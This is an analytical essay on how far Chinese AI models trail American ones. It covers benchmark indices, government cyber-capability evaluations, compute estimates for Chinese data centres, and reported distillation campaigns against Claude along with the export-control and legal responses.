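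Votes are also poor evidence of how well a model does difficult work, such as finishing a long programming job or breaking into a network. Many models can answer the questions most people ask, and a voter may choose a clear, friendly answer without checking whether it is right. The ranking is still good evidence that ordinary users would lose little by switching to a Chinese chatbot.

### Indices and gaps in months

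A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an index combines several benchmarks into one score. Researchers convert scores into a lead in months by looking up when an American model first reached the level that a Chinese model has now.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. An older Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

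The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 had changed since. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so the result depends on the date of measurement. The lag was 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot unveiled the model.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among models that anyone can download, China was therefore about three months ahead.

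*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its launch on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis also publishes. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had put the best open-weight model of the time three points behind. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from one version to the next, so these figures may not mean the lead suddenly widened. Raschka used the Progress Index for that reason.

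On the research group Epoch AI's own index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. Single releases change the estimated gap by much more than that one-month difference. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, finds its widest gap, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that uses other tests, finds the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek R1 one month later.

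A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is moving. Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did. If the task length for closed models doubles every T months, then

lag = T × log₂(1.74) ≈ 0.8 × T.

Mozilla put the doubling time, T, at 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that speed, the same difference in ability is a lag of only 2.9 months. So when American progress speeds up, the lag in months can shrink even though Chinese models are no closer in ability.

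### American government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models itself. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Others placed the same model much closer:

| Basis of the estimate | American models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
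| Tests that DeepSeek chose and reported, as CAISI read them | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | Not tied to one model | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

DeepSeek had a commercial reason to claim that it had caught up, so its admission that it had not is fairly credible. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, close to CAISI's result. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

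CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and committed itself to the list before seeing any results. It then estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, on the assumption that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, the best model tested, scored 1,260. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of success, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

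Yet on some of the same benchmarks V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 look almost identical.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 60% | 44% |
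| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek appears to have caught up on GPQA-Diamond, but it trails by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2. One reason for the difference is that both models are near the top of GPQA-Diamond, where even GPT-5.5 scores only 96 percent, so the test has little room left to separate them.

Another possible reason is practice, since the GPQA questions are public and a model's training data may include them or many like them. PortBench and the set of ARC puzzles that CAISI used are not public. But the tests also require different skills, so the table can't show how much of DeepSeek's good result on public tests comes from tuning. The LessWrong analysis compares eight private and nine public benchmarks and finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. That is consistent with tuning, although the private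 tests may also be harder or of a different kind.

The choice of weights matters too. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by about 5 points in a plain average of all nine benchmarks, and by about 8 points if each field gets equal weight, as in CAISI's method. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts three times as much as each of the three mathematics tests, all of which V4 Pro won. CAISI's weighting is reasonable, but other reasonable weightings would have produced a smaller lag. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also administers the export controls on AI chips, so it helps that the LessWrong analysis reached a similar figure on private tests.

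### Tests of hacking ability

Some American officials care less about a model's average ability than about whether it can attack computer networks. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models tested earlier had completed it in six and seven.

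The gap was wider when the models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the American models.

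The large difference in scores represented only a few months of progress, because American models had improved unusually fast at hacking tasks in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model equalled an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. In July AISI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and it now thinks the gap has broadly held.

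### Differences in how testers run the models

A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and amount of computation the tester gives it. CAISI notes that, for this reason, its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'.

Safeguards are a bigger problem for comparisons with China. American companies block many dangerous requests, so CAISI and AISI tested the American models with those blocks switched off. Other testers usually cannot do that. Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on one programming benchmark it did so every time. An index that includes such results partly measures the weaker model. It fairly reflects what a customer can buy, but it understates what Anthropic, or a government working with it, could do.

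Any fixed set of tests also measures the gap well for only a limited time. Early models fail nearly all of the hard questions and recent models answer nearly all of the easy ones, so the gap seems small in both periods even if it never changed. In its history of open models, the research firm SemiAnalysis judges earlier models by the benchmarks that defined the frontier in their time. That makes each comparison fairer, but it also makes it hard to compare the size of the gap across periods.

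### Stronger models that companies have not released

The comparisons above all use released models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Ten days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on the company's unreleased models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

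*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, lists scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Fable 5.2, the best released model, scored 179.4. Unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, an average rise of 3.5 points a month. At that rate, the November model's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 was equal to about two months of progress.

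If Moonshot had nothing better in private, adding those two months to Raschka's 93 days would make the true lag about five months. The sum is rough because it mixes two indices. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so the true lag depends on the difference between what the two sides are holding back. No Chinese company has published comparable scores.

The error could grow if the American companies keep future models for internal use only, which their staff were debating, according to Axios. Chinese models would then seem to catch up in every public ranking while the real lead stayed the same or widened.

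Kaplan's article also included pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure is harder to saturate than a benchmark, but its use for comparing countries is limited because it doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, according to 机器之心, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1.

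### Computing power

The American lead looks much larger in computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

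They worked from satellite photographs:

1. They counted the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat the units could remove. Four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
2. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears where fans were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's sales, with four months allowed for installation, to judge which chips were inside. They arrived at about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of an older type.
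4. They converted these into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard American AI chip. One 910C performs like about 0.76 of an H100.

Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. Horinger's capacity could be from about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's, and errors in the American figure would widen that range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

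One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but production figures support the same conclusion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. But some Nvidia chips go to companies outside America, and Chinese companies can use more than Huawei's output. They also rent chips in other countries, which a satellite survey of China would miss. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this foreign capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and more than all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March.

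### Why so large a gap in chips goes with a few months in models

A country with a fraction of the chips can stay within months of the leader partly because training one model takes less computation than outsiders had thought. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that public estimates have typically been too high. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieved 35 percent of that, Horinger would need

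10²⁶ / (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 3.5 million seconds,

or about six weeks, to complete a run of that size. This is optimistic, because it assumes that the whole site works on a single model and that Huawei's chips run as smoothly as Nvidia's. Still, it suggests that China does not need a Colossus 2 to train a model with as much computation as most Claude models.

In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) took Anthropic's statement as bad news for treaties that would rely on monitoring large computing sites. A reply pointed out that because the statement said "most", the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

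Besides final training runs, companies also use chips to run experiments, produce training data and serve customers, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The American advantage should therefore show up more in how many ideas a company can try and how many customers it can serve than in the score of its latest model.

The low figure for Claude can also support the opposite reading. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, part of the American lead is know-how that chip counts and estimates of training computation would not measure.

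### What outsiders can and cannot observe

Anyone with access to a released model can test it. If the developer has published the weights, a tester can also see how large the model is, remove its safeguards and measure what it costs to run. Satellites can photograph data centres, and company reports and trade data give a rough idea of how many chips a country has.

These observations leave out much of what matters to the size of the lead:

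- how good the unreleased models are, and when the developer finished them;
- what data and methods went into a model, including how much came from copying another company's;
- how much computation a training run used;
- what the chips in a data centre are doing, and for whom.

A released model shows only the minimum its developer can achieve. A photograph of a data center's cooling towers is less informative than one of missile launchers, partly because the same building could be used to train a frontier model or to run a shopping site's chatbot.

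Secret intelligence may fill some of these gaps. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government has a credible private estimate of China's chips, but argues that the government cannot know how China uses them unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

Chinese models are easier to examine than American ones in one respect, because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights. The public knows only what American companies choose to disclose about their unreleased models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible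 interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

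## Reports of copied and stolen AI models

Tests of released models show roughly how far behind China is, but they cannot show how much of its progress came from copying. In public debate, "theft" can mean any of four things, and each gives whoever does it something different.

| What a rival obtains | What it gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of one model, which it can modify | Chips to run the copy, and much of the knowledge needed to build a successor |
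| Training methods | Fewer failed experiments and better models of its own | Chips, data and engineers to apply the methods |
| Answers for distillation | Training data, and a strong model to check its own model's work | The original model, and chips to train on the answers |
| Restricted chips | The capacity to train and run models | Methods, data and engineers |

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called model weights the "crown jewels" of the leading AI companies. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She estimated that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to steal. A thief would save months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. Training methods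 are much easier to take, because a valuable one may fit in a sentence or two of an internal message, and researchers keep such knowledge when they change employers.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes several forms of distillation. A developer can ask a stronger model to write training examples, set out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing data, or grade another model's answers. In grading, the weaker model attempts a hard problem many times, the stronger one judges which attempts succeeded, and training reinforces those. Any model can check simple arithmetic, but only a very capable one can tell whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another language. Toner stressed that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot reproduce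 a whole model.

Chinese developers get restricted chips by smuggling them and by renting access to them. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The essay also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This did not break American rules at the time, because export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. DeepSeek's case is less clear. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, a senior American official said in February 2026 that the government believed the company had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

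### Thefts on the public record

As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. (A frontier model is one of the most advanced of its time.) Toner listed three thefts from the AI industry, and all of them involved something else:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology.
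- In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding guilty under the Economic Espionage Act, the first conviction under that law to involve AI. While working at Google, Ding had taken large amounts of confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips.
- In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies.

Toner did not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor thefts to China.

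The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found many ways the companies could improve their security immediately. But a lack of evidence does not show that large thefts have happened either, and fears of a missile gap, which also grew when evidence was lacking, proved wrong.

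Test results help a little more. If a Chinese company were selling a stolen American model as its own, the two models should perform alike on every kind of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 on science questions but trailed it badly on abstract puzzles. These results make it unlikely that V4 Pro is simply a copy of Opus 4.6, but they don't show whether someone is secretly using a stolen model.

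### What a stolen copy would do to a nine-month lead

Suppose that the best American model is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, and that both countries improve at the same steady pace. If a Chinese company then steals the American model's weights, the gap falls to zero that day.

If the company learns nothing from the copy, the gap starts to grow again at once, because the copy stays as it is while American developers carry on. After one month the gap is one month, and after six months it is six. Throughout this time the company's own models remain nine months behind the American ones. Nine months after the theft they reach the level of the stolen copy, which is then of no further use, and the gap stays at nine. So t months after the theft,

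gap = t or 9, whichever is smaller.

Over the first year the gap averages 5.6 months instead of nine. To keep it small, the thief has to steal again and again.

| Time between thefts | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 9 months | 6.8 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 5.6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

Learning from the copy narrows the gap more permanently. If studying it moves the company's own research forward by three months, the gap grows back to six months instead of nine and stays there without another theft. If each theft lets the company make up a third of its remaining lag, three thefts reduce that lag from nine months to six, then four, then 2.7. A company that learned everything from the copy would catch up permanently, provided it could then match the American pace.

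Even after catching up with its rival, the company would need chips for experiments to keep pace. If a shortage made its research 10 percent slower than the rival's, it would fall behind by 1.2 months every year.

A thief's supply of chips also limits what it can do with the copy itself. Just loading a three-terabyte model would fill the memory of about 38 Nvidia H100s, and serving many users would take many such groups of chips. The largest American data centre has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, so if both ran the same model, the American site could do in a day what would take Horinger two weeks. The difference in capacity matters a great deal if the model is meant to do research or run much of an economy, but less if it is meant to break into computer networks, where a few hundred copies might do serious damage.

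Distillation fits the example differently because it gradually speeds up a rival's own programme and never closes the gap in a day. The measured lead also already reflects any past distillation. If distillation has saved Chinese companies three months, a nine-month lead would have been twelve without it. People who disagree about distillation mostly disagree about how many months it has saved, which the measured lead does not show.

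### DeepSeek R1 and the accusations that followed

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Many people called its release a Sputnik moment. Like Sputnik, it was a public achievement by a rival that many Americans had thought was further behind. But anyone could download and test R1, so there was little doubt about what it could do. People instead disputed how DeepSeek had made it so cheaply.

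Some Americans already suspected distillation. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, made the first detailed accusation, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models, but said the three companies had violated its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. The same month, OpenAI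 told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had got round its access restrictions. Google reported similar activity without naming the companies responsible.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of training R1. It concludes that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger, but by these estimates a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large.

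MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges, more than 13 million, and Moonshot for 3.4 million, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which compiles Anthropic's figures. The paper is by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. DeepSeek, the company that had caused the alarm, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, or less than 1 percent. If these were of average length, they contained 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 examples contained.

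That shows that a total for several companies is a poor guide to what any one of them gained. It doesn't clear DeepSeek, because Anthropic could count only what it detected, and only on Claude. DeepSeek also used Claude partly to grade answers, according to Just Security, and even a short grade can be valuable.

The numbers then grew quickly. In June Anthropic accused operators connected with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. It describes five distillation campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026)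 counts seven companies in the same report. The announcements cover overlapping periods, so their totals cannot be added together.

Some of this traffic may not have produced training data. Begeek mentions a campaign linked to Moonshot that used Claude to analyse images from surveillance cameras. American officials say MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool for its own software development. Anthropic had reason to object to both uses, but neither is distillation in the usual sense.

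### The American agencies' advisory

The American government made its strongest public accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knew. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. That figure came from a report on V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1.

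The agencies go further than the companies, which reported what they had seen on their own services. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, but their account of R1 contains an error or at least a serious ambiguity. They list a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 and after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models, but the list would still not explain the R1 that caused the shock in January.

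The agencies are more specific about Moonshot, which they say took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that American and British testers examined in July. In its September report, Anthropic mentions a single distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and this may be the same case. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to use, so not everything on the list is evidence of wrongdoing.

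The agencies argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The scale does show that the companies wanted the data. But to show that the companies depended on it, the agencies would need evidence of how much worse the models would have been without it, and the advisory gives none.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry also said that distillation is a normal practice that American companies use too, and that calling it an attack was a double standard. These replies are in tension, because whether the practice is normal matters only if the accused companies engaged in it.

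### The case for alarm

CNAS worries that distillation makes securing a model's weights less useful. American companies have invested heavily in protecting the weights, but a rival can train its own model on the answers without obtaining them. Once one Chinese developer has copied an ability this way, others can distil it from that developer's model. Because the American companies' chips produce the answers, the Chinese companies can save their own scarce chips for other work.

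The report predicts that these gains will matter more as AI starts to speed up AI research, and cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. It also warns about how the Chinese state will use better models. A Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has already worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek.

CNAS admits that nobody outside these companies can measure how much distillation has helped. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation could explain why Chinese models do worse on abstract puzzles than on science and programming, but so could a decision by their developers to spend limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

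The report therefore relies on indirect evidence. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that Chinese companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer seemed to confirm that distillation is widespread. Epoch AI found that distillation improved some publicly available models on particular benchmarks. China also has few companies that sell expert-written training data, so its AI developers may be getting such data from American models instead. Above all, CNAS argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they kept distilling when it did not help them.

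That last argument is only partly convincing, because answers from a commercial AI service cost little compared with a training run, and a company would buy them even for a small improvement. CNAS sells no AI models, so it is more disinterested than the companies, but most of its evidence about scale comes from them.

Anthropic argues in its *2028* essay, published in May 2026, that Chinese developers have the talent, data and energy to compete but not the chips. It says they stay close by getting American chips despite the export controls and by distilling American models. If the United States stopped both, Anthropic says, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

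Anthropic gives two main reasons for wanting such a lead. The first is that it does not want China's government to be the first able to use the best models, because a government in that position could use them for repression and cyberattacks. The second is that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. This agrees with the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, in which a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. But in their model the leader is careful because it knows it is ahead, and a leader that expects rivals to steal its work might not feel so secure.

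A lead of 12 to 24 months would be 3 to 15 months longer than a nine-month lead. The essay offers this range as a possibility, without a calculation behind it. Much depends on how closely progress follows computing power. In May Anthropic wrote that most gains in capability had historically come from using more computing power. In December its co-founder Sam McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Both statements can be true, because they cover different periods and finding better algorithms also takes chips. But if algorithms matter more than they used to, then so do leaked secrets and researchers changing jobs, which chip controls don't prevent.

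Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek sell competing models at much lower prices and the measures Anthropic recommends would hold them back. But it also knows more than any outsider about what happened on its own service. Its interest is therefore a reason to treat its estimate of the consequences more cautiously than its count of the exchanges.

### The doubters

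Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence for the distillation and that it clearly helped Chinese companies. But she said it was unlikely to be "the sole—or even primary—factor" in their ability to follow American companies so quickly. Other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, were at least as important, she said, and Chinese researchers were "genuinely innovative".

Toner had practical reasons for saying so. If Congress concentrated on distillation, companies might neglect break-ins and disloyal employees, through which they could lose model weights or training methods. Strict measures against distillation would also block some honest customers. And Toner wanted AI companies to tell the public and the government more about their models, so she had reason to worry that they would use fear of theft as an excuse for secrecy.

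She testified in April, when the largest published figure was 16 million exchanges. The September figure was about twelve times higher, which makes it more likely that distillation is important. It is hard to say how much more likely, because Chinese companies may have made more requests, Anthropic may have become better at detecting them, or both.

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the Chinese case in more detail than the Commerce Ministry did. It accuses the Americans of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained their Alpaca and Vicuna models on material from OpenAI's models, and nobody called it theft. The American programming company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after outside developers noticed. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5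 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

The comparison with the books is the strongest of these, because Anthropic also took material without permission and used it to build a commercial product. The university models were research projects, which most people in the field accept as long as nobody uses them to compete with the original. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, so Cursor did not need deception to get them, though it can be criticised for its silence. The CNAS report's definition gives the complaint some support, because it restricts "adversarial distillation" to work done for a foreign adversary or for companies under an adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that did the same thing would not count.

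Fudan University also argues that distillation cannot supply the design of a model or make it efficient to run, and that Chinese companies have made advances in both. Its best example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts. Fudan says American companies want the government to protect them because their enormous investments lose value when a competitor can reach similar results cheaply. That describes their interest fairly, but they would have this interest whether or not the accusations were true.

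Fudan is a state university, and its reply follows the government's position closely. That makes it more telling that Fudan calls distillation a shortcut and expects American restrictions to cause a short-term shortage of high-quality training data. Neither side claims that distillation is worthless or that it is enough to build a leading model. Toner's view fits this evidence best, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many months distillation saves.

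### Laws, controls and their first effects

The White House responded on 23 April 2026 with a memo by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He called for government and industry to share information and coordinate their defences, and said the administration would explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. The rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through an industry group.

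The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. Under existing law, the companies that distilled Claude broke a contract, but no court has clearly decided whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and American prosecutors could rarely reach defendants in China.

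Just Security therefore proposes starting with the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms, and moving to financial sanctions if the distillation continues. The article concedes that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, for which the United States has few substitutes. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on the list over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise the Chinese military.

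The toughest new measure was a rule on remote access to advanced American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence if they use such chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

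The distillation reports alone do not explain this rule. The House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill against the same loophole in January, a month before Anthropic's first accusation. Policy had also not moved steadily in one direction. In January the administration made it easier for Chinese companies to apply for Nvidia's H200 chips.

Early signs suggest that both kinds of restriction are having an effect. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its computing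 power abroad.

These reports come from anonymous sources, and a company that is behind schedule may want to blame Washington. But they are some of the most direct evidence available, because they describe what happened when distillation became harder. Z.AI kept working, and on 23 November it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, built on one it already had.

Moonshot's forecast can also be used to estimate roughly how the chip rule might change the measured lead. Suppose that each new Chinese model is three months behind at release. With releases every six months, the lead grows from three months to nine before the next model appears, and averages six. With releases once a year, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. That average would still be shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for, unless the models were also further behind at release.

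## Published comparisons between the missile scares and AI

Several writers have compared the fear of losing an AI lead to the missile gap, usually to warn against accepting that fear too readily. They rarely mention the window of vulnerability, although it is in some ways the closer parallel.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes two mistaken American "sprints". One was the rush to build ICBMs during the missile gap. The other was the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb, though Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The article urges scepticism about an "AI gap" with China, on the grounds that the United States and its allies dominated the chip supply chain, the most influential research and the competition for talent.

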